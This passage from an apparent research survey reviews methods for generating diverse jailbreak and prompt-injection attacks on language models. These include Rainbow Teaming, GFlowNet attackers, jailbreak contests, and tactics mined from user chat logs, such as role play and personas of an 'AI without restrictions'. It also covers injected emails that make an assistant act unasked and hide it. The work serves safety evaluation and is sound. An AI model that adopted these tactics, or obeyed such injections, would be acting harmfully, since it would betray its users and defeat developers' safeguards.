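Another approach does without a weight by making each prompt compete only with prompts of the same kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attack prompts, using an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. They drew up a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search repeats these steps:

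1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new harm and then the new style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
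5. Keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe response.

A mediocre attack in an unusual style therefore survives until a better attack in that style replaces it. It can also be rewritten into attacks for other cells. The full method outperformed a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

One search can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than another but cover less of the grid. Suppose a search fills 60 of the 100 cells with one prompt each, and 54 of those prompts succeed. Its coverage is 60% and its ASR is 90%. If another search fills all 100 cells and 60 prompts succeed, its ASR is 60%, although it has found weaknesses in six more cells. A collapsed generator that writes 1,000 successful prompts for one cell has an ASR of 100% and a coverage of 1%.

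Coverage also doesn't show where the gaps are. The 60 filled cells might be scattered across the grid, or they might make up six complete styles, with the other four never tested. An empty cell doesn't mean the target is safe there, since the search may not have tried it enough.

After 2,000 iterations, the prompts in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. The search could therefore find a prompt that elicited an unsafe response for nearly every cell of the archive. Because these rates cover only the prompts that survived the search, they don't measure how likely a typical new attack is to work.

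The third step was important for variety. With a similarity filter that discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts, the archive had an ASR of 92% and a self-BLEU of 0.42. Without the filter, the ASR was 99% and the self-BLEU was 0.79, because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. A full grid therefore doesn't guarantee variety. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it writes the prompt and doesn't use a classifier to check that the finished prompt belongs there.

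How well the attacks worked on other models depended on which model they were developed against. Prompts developed against Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, when any of four responses could count as a success. Prompts developed against Mistral succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Llama 2. Reused prompts can therefore understate a strong model's weaknesses, especially if the tester developed them on a weak one. Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that the method was also used to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

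### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold, instead of one prompt per cell. Pairwise comparison becomes slow when a cell holds many prompts, so a judge scores each response by the probability that it is unsafe. This is faster, but it has two drawbacks that had led Samvelyan and colleagues to reject such scores. Language models agree better with people when they compare two responses, and once a prompt reaches the top of a fixed scale, the search can't recognise a better one.

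Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming for 1,000 iterations, starting from six public datasets. When they kept only the highest-scoring RainbowPlus prompt in each cell, to match Rainbow Teaming's limit, RainbowPlus's attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 82% to 90%, depending on the dataset, compared with 36% to 47% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, it was 66% to 91%, compared with 3% to 14%.

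These Rainbow Teaming figures are far below the ones its inventors reported. The targets differ, and Dang and colleagues also used a much smaller model to rewrite the prompts (3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion) and ran half as many iterations. Some of the advantage over Rainbow Teaming may therefore come from comparing against a weak version of it.

RainbowPlus also produced far more prompts than Rainbow Teaming, for example 10,418 against Ministral 8B, compared with 100. Both methods had a reported diversity of 0.84, on a scale where 1 means no shared wording. But Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score from the version with one prompt per cell, because self-BLEU is too slow to compute on the full collection. The score therefore doesn't measure how varied the 10,418 prompts are, and many could be close variants of one another.

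On HarmBench, RainbowPlus averaged an ASR of 81.1% across 12 models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method. A goal counted as achieved if any of its prompts succeeded. RainbowPlus's ASR was about 94% on ten older open models with around 7 billion parameters, but only 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4.1 Nano, at 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus does worse on robust models because it has no warm-up phase to refine its attacks.

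### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues rewarded their attacker for novelty instead of using a grid. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. Its reward combined the toxicity of the target's response with two measures of a prompt's novelty, one based on shared word sequences and the other on embeddings. Both compared the prompt with everything the attacker had generated during training. The reward also included a bonus for randomness and a penalty for unnatural text.

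The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and Dolly, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The method found at least as many effective prompts as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. Rewarding the attacker for getting varied responses from the target worked less well, because the attacker could still get them with prompts that resembled earlier ones.

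The embedding reward becomes less effective at penalising copies as the history of prompts grows. As published, it is the negative sum of a prompt's similarities to all earlier prompts. With 10,000 earlier prompts and an average similarity of 0.2, a typical new prompt scores −2,000 and an exact copy of one earlier prompt scores about −2,000.8, so the reward barely distinguishes them. It still penalises a prompt that resembles thousands of others, which is enough to discourage total collapse. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which describes another reinforcement learning method, found that such history-based rewards encourage diversity at first but work less well as training continues.

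Beutel and colleagues generate attacks in two steps. A language model first produces a large and varied list of goals, either from a few examples or by converting an existing dataset, and gives each goal its own criterion for success. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve those goals. The separate criteria make it possible to train attackers to use prompt injections. A single judge would not work for these, because an instruction to answer in a particular style is harmless in one conversation and a sign of hijacking in another.

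The attacker still relied on a few tactics, so they had it write five attacks in a row for each goal and rewarded it for making each one unlike its predecessors. Simple embedding distance would mix up the goal and the style. To separate them, they found the directions in the embeddings that describe the goals and subtracted that part from each attack's embedding. The reward for attack *p*_T uses what remains:

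$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

If the new attack has style similarities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 to three earlier ones, the reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Only the closest match counts, so a copy gets a low reward even if most of the earlier attacks are different. But the comparison covers only the attacks in one short sequence, so the attacker could use the same five tactics for every goal.

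The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attacks per goal. Both diversity columns report embedding distances, and the second leaves out the part that describes the goal.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward (Hong and colleagues) | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
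| Separate goals, one step | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several steps | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several steps, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The style reward raised style diversity but lowered the success rate somewhat, and none of the trained attackers was as varied as the untrained one. Results also differed a lot between training runs. The success rate for the curiosity reward was 69%, plus or minus about 42 percentage points, so it is a poor estimate of what another run would produce.

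Prompt injections were harder. With the style reward, the attacker succeeded less often (35% versus 42% without it) but had higher style diversity (0.62 versus 0.50).

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what the generator learns instead of adding a bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attack with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

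$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x')$$

If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then *Z* is 1.8 and the generator should produce them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time, rather than dropping the weaker two.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) introduced this method for attack prompts and used a second training phase to smooth the result. It reports that earlier methods collapsed or failed to find effective attacks, even with explicit rewards for novelty. It also reports that the new attacks transferred well between targets, and that models trained to resist them also resisted attacks from other reinforcement learning methods.

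Proportional sampling still requires a trade-off. Suppose one strong attack has a reward of 1 and 10,000 useless prompts have a reward of 0.001 each. The useless prompts have a combined reward of 10, so the generator would produce the strong attack only 9% of the time. Squaring the rewards would raise that to 99%. The exponent therefore controls the trade-off much as the weight λ does, and too high an exponent brings back the collapse.

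The probabilities also apply to individual texts, not to tactics. If one tactic has 100 effective wordings and another has only one, and all 101 prompts have the same reward, the first tactic makes up about 99% of the output. *DiveR-CT* objects that nothing in the method encourages the generator to search for new kinds of attack. An attack can't get its proper share of samples until the generator has found it.

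GFlowNets are also hard to train. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to estimating *Z*, a sum over every possible prompt. They avoid this by comparing attacks in pairs. The ratio of two attacks' probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards, so *Z* cancels out. They also mask unreliable rewards, since noise from the judge speeds up collapse, and add a fluency term because generators can get stuck producing gibberish. They claim better attack performance and diversity than earlier methods. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* followed in August 2026.

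### Training several attackers on one grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine a GFlowNet with a grid of 154 cells, each pairing one of 14 harms with one of 11 styles. They train four GPT-2 attackers and divide the styles among them. In each training step, an attacker receives a cell, and its reward is the product of the response's toxicity, the probability that the response belongs to the assigned harm, and the probability that the prompt has the assigned style. Every 400 steps, the method reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most.

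They measured coverage and a QD-Score, which adds up the toxicity of the best prompt in each filled cell and so has a maximum of 154. The table shows coverage, with the QD-Score in brackets. Ruby Teaming is a variant of Rainbow Teaming that stores past successes.

| Source of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and another public dataset | 11% (6.6) | 12% (2.2) | 13% (3.1) |
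| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (45.5) | 82% (74.8) | 54% (64.6) |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

The public prompts filled only 17 to 20 cells. This is about what one would expect, because a dataset of plain requests could fill at most the 14 cells for straightforward requests, one for each harm.

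Nearly all of the new method's lead over the GFlowNet comes from coverage, meaning that it found attacks in more cells. Its attacks weren't consistently stronger. On Llama, dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet. The new method's average is also slightly lower on Gemma, but slightly higher on Qwen.

The comparison favours the new method, because its reward used the same 154 cells as the test, while the GFlowNet was trained without them. Coverage also ignores balance, so a generator could write 99% of its prompts in a single style and still score well. This may be why reinforcement learning for success alone reached 58% coverage or more here, although it collapsed almost completely in Beutel and colleagues' experiment.

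GPT-4.1 had judged the styles, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them to check whether their method's lead depended on the judge. The QD-Score on Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for the new method and from 80.2 to 71.7 for the GFlowNet, but the ranking didn't change. The new method's prompts developed against Gemma also transferred better to larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, than the other methods' prompts did. Still, most targets with detailed results in this literature are small open models, now well behind the strongest systems.

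### When the judge is wrong

A generator that searches for high scores will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the target model's weaknesses. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2, but the examples they published look harmless. In one, the attacker asked about becoming a doctor, and Llama 2 replied that a language model couldn't pursue a medical career. The classifier gave this a 94% probability of being toxic. Three other examples are similarly confused and inoffensive. Many of the 196 successes may therefore be classifier errors, though four examples are too few to estimate how many.

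When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that get help with cyberattacks, an automated judge counted every prompt in the archive as successful for all four targets. Human experts put the success rates at 80% to 94%. For ordinary safety prompts, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 83% of the time. But a search keeps the prompts with the highest scores, and prompts that the judge overrates are more likely to be among them. Agreement on a random sample can therefore overstate how reliable the judge is on the final archive.

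Using the same judge for training and testing makes this harder to detect. Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier both as part of the reward and to measure success. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge toxicity in both roles, and their check with a second model changed only the style labels. Rainbow Teaming's results are more convincing in this respect, because neither of the classifiers that measured its ASR decided which prompts stayed in the archive.

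An attack may also be counted as successful whenever the target says something unsafe, even if it isn't what the attacker was supposed to obtain. When Beutel and colleagues scored the jailbreaks by the criterion for each goal, the success rate of the multi-step attackers fell from around 80% to 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier regardless of the goal, so the varied list of goals added less variety to the harms than the design suggests.

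Rainbow Teaming shows a similar drop. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to write 1,000 prompts for JailbreakBench's 100 goals, apparently with Llama 2 as the target. JailbreakBench's judge counted eight prompts as successful, covering seven goals, while Llama Guard counted 66, covering 41. Rainbow Teaming still did better than PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt for one goal. But even by Llama Guard's count, its success rate was far below the 92% ASR in the main experiment, where the search could settle on whatever unsafe response was easiest to get within a category. The ASR from such an open-ended search is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker with a particular goal would succeed.

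### Telling a new tactic from a new phrasing

A grid can't reveal a tactic that its designer left out. Rainbow Teaming's rewriting model works from handwritten examples of each style. Wang and colleagues took 10 of their 11 styles from Rainbow Teaming and added only one, the straightforward request. If a search found a new tactic, the judge would have to assign the prompt to the closest existing style. Dang and colleagues list the manual choice of categories as a limitation of RainbowPlus, and Wang and colleagues leave the effect of other category schemes to future work.

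Rewards based on embeddings don't depend on a fixed list, but odd wording can raise them without adding variety. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. They also report that the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though the metrics showed some diversity.

RainbowPlus started with prompts from public datasets, Wang and colleagues started with AdvBench and another public collection, and Beutel and colleagues derived their jailbreak goals from attacks that Anthropic had published. Generators built this way may mostly recombine known goals and known disguises. The diversity figures above can't rule this out, because none of them measures novelty relative to published attacks.

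Recombination can still expose weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of their generated prompts, and the ASR on 300 held-out prompts from the same generator fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the new archive had an ASR of 39%. The held-out test had therefore greatly overstated the model's robustness to this method. The second search appears to have used the same ten styles, and if so, new variations on known tactics were enough to get past the fine-tuning.

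Showing that a generator has found a new tactic requires stronger evidence than a large embedding distance. People who know the published attacks, but not where the prompt came from, should be unable to match it to an existing tactic. The attack should also still work when it is reworded and applied to other goals. If it fails after light rewording, its success probably depended on the exact text. Removing only the supposedly new element should lower the success rate. Otherwise, the attack's success may come from a familiar element.

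Training can also test whether a tactic is new. Suppose a developer trains a model on all the known tactics until new wordings of them succeed only 2% of the time, but a candidate tactic still succeeds 30% of the time. The developer then trains one copy on 50 examples of the candidate and another on 50 more examples of known tactics. If the candidate's success rate on fresh prompts falls to 3% in the first copy but stays near 30% in the second, the candidate's examples share something that the known tactics lack. If it falls equally in both, the candidate was probably a variation on something the model had nearly learned to resist. The fresh prompts need different goals and wording from the 50 training examples. Otherwise, the first copy might only have learned to recognise the text.

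## New attacks from people and real use

Generators that start from published prompts and a fixed list of styles mostly recombine known attacks. People can supply tactics that aren't on the list because they draw on their jobs, their languages and what is currently circulating on forums. But their motives, such as a salary, a prize or wanting an answer, affect which attacks end up in the data.

### Expert teams and paid crowds

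Developers employ specialists to find failures before a release. These specialists can spend days on one weakness, and a chemist among them can tell whether an answer about a toxic gas would work. Companies usually treat red teaming as confidential, so these attacks rarely become public. Outsiders mostly see the work indirectly, as when OpenAI used strategies from its internal red team in a jailbreak test.

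Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a public dataset from 2024, is a partial exception. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) reports that the dataset's red teamers recorded their strategy and reasoning, and that these notes informed its labels for seven tactics. Such notes reduce the guesswork in labelling, although an attacker can be wrong about why a prompt worked.

Paid crowds are easier to recruit than specialists. The best-known public example is Anthropic's 2022 collection of about 38,000 attacks. Anthropic labelled the tactics but, as Giarrusso and colleagues note, has not released the labels. The attacks are fairly simple. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreaks in real conversations, found an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt in a sample of 500, compared with 6.3 in the user-written jailbreaks it collected. Pay may be part of the reason. A practitioner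 who hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check harm labels worried that anonymous workers would rush to earn credits. Someone paid per attack has the same incentive to write the first thing that comes to mind.

### Contests and games

Contests attract people who enjoy breaking things, and the organisers decide what counts as a successful attack. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a secret. Entrants in HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition that collected about 600,000 prompts, had to make a model output a particular string. Both produced many ways to hijack a model, but few examples of what a criminal would want a hijacked model to do.

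*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic contest, organised mainly by Microsoft researchers. Entrants wrote an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant would later read it. The email had to get past one or more defences and make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. The organisers explained how the defences worked, told entrants which steps of each attempt had succeeded, and didn't penalise failed attempts. Prizes depended on how early a team solved a level and how hard the level was. Several of the winners are co-authors of the paper and work for the security company Trend Micro.

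The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan, covers a wider range of tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its first round, in which entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. The models acted as agents that wrote code, operated a computer or used tools such as email. In most scenarios, the attack had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply.

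Giarrusso and colleagues ran a much smaller challenge at Sapienza University of Rome. Master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. Their nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased answers to extracting a hidden word.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Released to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 | About 3,000 different prompts | All submissions |
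| Gray Swan arena, first round | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 95 attacks and the test software |
| Sapienza challenge | 48 | 1,364 conversations | 185 | All conversations |

The number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of useful attacks. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different prompts, but only about 29,000 triggered the email tool, and about 3,000 did so without being caught. The rest are failed attempts, which can still help researchers study how attackers learn but should not count as tested attacks.

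The ASR in a contest also doesn't measure a model's weakness in the usual way. If a team fails 99 times and then succeeds, the ASR is 1%, even though the team has broken the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report what share of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it. When GPT-4o-mini was the target and the attack also had to leak a figure from another email, this share was 60% against a text classifier, 32% against a language model acting as judge, and 17% against all the defences together. In the Gray Swan arena, the ASR was also a share of all attempts, and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants chose which models to attack, though the organisers hid the models' names to limit favouritism.

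### How varied contest attacks are

A large field of entrants doesn't guarantee variety. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the contest. This could mean that entrants still had many new ideas, but it could also mean that they kept changing a few words in attacks that already worked, since the organisers removed only exact copies.

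The students in Rome also relied on familiar tricks. Just over half of their conversations used role play or a fictional setting, and many cast the model as an AI without restrictions, an idea that had circulated online for years. These conversations succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for plain requests. Attacks built around trigger strings from earlier research succeeded 23.5% of the time, but there were only 51.

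Abdelnabi and colleagues did more to force variety in LLMail-Inject. Before the second phase, they blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them, and strengthened the other defences. The original classifier caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks and 43% of the second's, so the new attacks seem to have been harder for text classifiers to detect. But a detector that uses a model's internal activations did better on the second phase than on the first.

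Their evidence on overall diversity is mixed. One clustering method divided the prompts into 500 groups, but the analyst chose that number in advance, so it isn't a finding. The 20 largest groups had 1,000 to 3,000 prompts each and together made up between 10% and 29% of the dataset. A second method, which sets the number of groups from the data, produced 198 and left 45% of the prompts unassigned. Both methods compared word frequencies, so unusual wording could make an old tactic look new.

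Prize rules can skew the data in less obvious ways. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200, and a rival could take the prize with a shorter one, so entrants had a reason to cut the small talk and context that a real malicious email might need. LLMail-Inject has a different bias, because nearly all of its attacks have the same goal, sending an email. This made the levels comparable but left out most of what an agent can do.

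### Contest attacks against template benchmarks

Despite these limits, the attacks in LLMail-Inject revealed weaknesses that earlier benchmarks had missed. Those benchmarks typically have 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR below 5% on the earlier benchmarks and 32% on LLMail-Inject. GPT-5's ASR was at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks and 22.8% on the contest attacks, even though entrants had developed them against other, mostly weaker models.

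Selection may explain part of the gap, because the contest prompts had an advantage if Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed only those that had already triggered the tool, as they did when testing detectors. The email setting could also be harder to defend than the tasks in other benchmarks. Still, many of the contest attacks read like ordinary work emails and lack the stock phrases that a defence may have learned to detect.

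An automated generator can also use human tactics to write new attacks. GPT-5.4 sorted the successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families and wrote 500 new prompts from the list. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Failed prompts were not revised, so these counts underestimate what a persistent attacker could do, but they show that the tactics also work in new prompts.

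### Mining tactics from user conversations

Chat logs contain attacks by people who want the answer rather than a prize, and who decide for themselves which harm to pursue and when to stop. Some developers can search their own traffic, and OpenAI's Production Benchmarks imitate such conversations, but outside researchers depend on the few collections that are public. *WildTeaming at Scale*, by a team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, used two of these, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

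The team first took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response. It sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 whose responses another classifier judged harmful. The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request in each prompt from its disguise and listed the tactics used, including any that seemed new. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics. After merging those with similar definitions, the team had 5,688 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the harm in a joke.

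The team applied the same analysis to existing attack collections and safety training data.

| Source | Prompts analysed | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| DAN (jailbreak templates) | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| TrustLLM (jailbreak templates) | 1,400 | 280 | 3.24 |
| PAIR (automated attacks) | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| Anthropic's human attacks | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |
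| Safe-RLHF (safety training data) | 500 | 84 | 2.07 |

The user conversations have by far the most distinct tactics, but also by far the most prompts. DAN has more than twice as many distinct tactics per prompt analysed, but this doesn't show that DAN is more varied, because each additional prompt tends to add fewer new tactics as a collection grows. A fair comparison would use equal-sized samples from every source. The selection rules also favour the user prompts over an ordinary sample of crowd attacks, because the user prompts had all succeeded against a model.

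It is also unclear how different the 5,688 tactics are from one another. One log contained 2,526 of them and the other 3,903, so only about 740 appear in both. The overlap is probably small partly because users have far more tactics than two logs can capture, and partly because the method counts slight variations of one tactic separately.

The filters removed some of the most interesting cases. They dropped attacks subtle enough that the moderation tool flagged neither side of the conversation, and the single-turn rule excluded attacks that needed several messages to work. The logs also reflect who used those two services and which tricks they thought worth trying on the models of 2023 and early 2024.

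### From tactics to WildJailbreak

The team built new attacks by having a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using a few randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers then discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. When one working attack per goal was enough, this method succeeded about as often as PAIR on 159 HarmBench goals (93% vs. 94% on Vicuna and 80% vs. 79% on GPT-4).

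WildTeaming's advantage over PAIR appeared when each method had to find several different attacks on the same goal. The score was the average of five rates, which were how often a method found one, two, three, four and five sufficiently different successes in 30 tries. WildTeaming scored 88% on Vicuna and 60% on GPT-4, while PAIR scored 60% and 45%. A pool of human tactics evidently helped the generator avoid repeating itself.

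The same method produced WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has four parts:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, written by GPT-4 and paired with refusals
- 50,050 harmless requests that resemble them, paired with helpful answers
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised with two to seven of the mined tactics
- 78,706 harmless requests disguised in the same way

Only the tactics come from real users. Language models wrote the requests, the disguised versions and the responses, and the team acknowledges that this text doesn't fully resemble what people write.

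It then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, with and without safety data. The WildJailbreak version added 50,000 examples from each of the four parts. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last column.

| Safety data added | Direct HarmBench requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak test attacks | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
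| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Training on direct harmful requests barely helped against disguised ones, so a model that refuses AdvBench-style prompts may have learned little about jailbreaks. When trained without the harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. General ability hardly suffered, with a slightly lower score on one test of following instructions and a higher score on another.

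The 1.7% attack success rate overstates the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The same procedure produced the training and test attacks, while the DAN templates came from elsewhere and succeeded 14.0% of the time. DAN was slightly less effective than the WildJailbreak attacks on the model without safety data, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Even so, the drop in DAN's success rate from 66.0% on that model to 14.0% is a large improvement. The model trained on earlier public data did worse, at 27.3%, even though that data included DAN.

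These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the human tactics. The team varied the type and amount of training data but didn't train a comparison model on tactics that a language model had invented. Better-written refusals could also explain some of the improvement over earlier data.

### What practitioners report

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on 22 interviews with practitioners, ten who reused existing datasets and twelve who created their own. Some reused a dataset because little else was available, and others because they wanted results comparable with those of earlier papers that had used it.

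Like AdvBench, BeaverTails drew criticism for repetition. One practitioner said it listed more than 100 harmful actions but mostly reworded the same few. People who reused datasets rarely questioned the definitions of harm that came with them. One who did removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, which would be all the copyright prompts it has, because he disagreed with their labels.

Four practitioners collected interactions between people and models. One ran contests, one held sessions in Spanish and Basque, and one studied forum users who were trying to "tame" a Korean chatbot. Three of the four credited varied participants and scenarios for the diversity of their data, but the study didn't measure that diversity. One practitioner fixed 22 risk categories before collecting data, which can hide unexpected harms. Another sorted the conversations into six categories afterwards, which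 depends more on the researcher's judgement.

The 22 interviewees are not typical of the people who test commercial models. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Nineteen studied only single-turn attacks. Collecting prompts from people will not fill these gaps if the researchers set the tasks and discard prompts that don't fit.

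### What human data cost

The first Gray Swan round paid about $4.60 in prize money per successful attack, or $15 for each of the 2,679 attacks that the organisers selected for a benchmark, not counting staff and computing costs. Successful attacks also take more attempts when defences are better. In LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to beat a text classifier and 506 to beat a language model acting as judge.

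Someone also has to read the results. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, but an interviewee whose contest produced more than two million said manual review was infeasible at that scale. Automatic judges spare people from reading large amounts of disturbing material, but their errors make success rates unreliable. A reasonable compromise is for people to review a random sample and the cases on which two automatic judges disagree. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of their model-written labels and found 198 correct.

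Privacy is mainly a problem with chatbot logs. Entrants in LLMail-Inject knew that the organisers would publish their submissions, and the mailbox they attacked was synthetic. But people talking to a chatbot may mention their health, their employer or someone they are angry with, and deleting names doesn't always hide who they are. WildTeaming's approach helps here because a researcher can publish a tactic without the conversation it came from.

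Novelty is the hardest quality to preserve in these datasets. Microsoft's team released all of LLMail-Inject and suggested using it for training, so a high score on it may soon show only that a developer trained on it. Anthropic's human-written attacks are already in the training data of guardrails such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Gray Swan released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model and failed on every closed model. This keeps the stronger attacks private but gives outsiders an unusually weak sample.

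Withheld attacks don't stay new to everyone either. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and a developer that trains on them can no longer use them as an independent test. The organisers respond by collecting more attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August, followed by a three-week bug bounty against agents in commercial use. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls the bounty the largest AI red-teaming challenge so far.

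## Renewable and private benchmarks

New attacks, whether from people or generators, allow a fair comparison of systems only if every system faces the same prompts or the results are corrected for the differences. If one developer reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% for its own red team's attacks and another reports 12% for attacks from a contest, readers can't tell which system is safer. But prompts become less useful as people reuse them. Some benchmark builders therefore make their benchmarks renewable by rerunning a fixed procedure to generate new prompts, while others keep their prompts private.

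### Turning published attacks into a benchmark

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, build a renewable benchmark from existing material in five steps:

1. Take the 200 standard seed goals from HarmBench.
2. Run four published attack methods on every goal, using four small open models as practice targets. These development models are Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.
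3. Pool the resulting attack prompts and count how many development models each one breaks.
4. Choose 500 prompts from the pool by a fixed selection rule.
5. Send those 500 prompts to the models under evaluation, none of which helped to produce them.

Generating the attack prompts is resource-intensive, but it happens only once because every target gets the same stored prompts. A HarmBench user, by contrast, has to rerun many attack methods against each new target.

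Zhang and colleagues judge the result by four measures. Let *B* be the benchmark, *G* the set of seed goals and *M* the set of models under evaluation. Effectiveness is the average ASR over those models:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(B)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathrm{ASR}(m;B)$$

Separability is the share of model pairs that the benchmark clearly tells apart. If *C*ᵢ is the 95% confidence interval for model *i*'s ASR, then

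$$\mathrm{Sep}(B)=\frac{1}{\binom{|M|}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[C_i\cap C_j=\emptyset]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the two intervals don't overlap and 0 if they do. Versatility and coverage both count goals:

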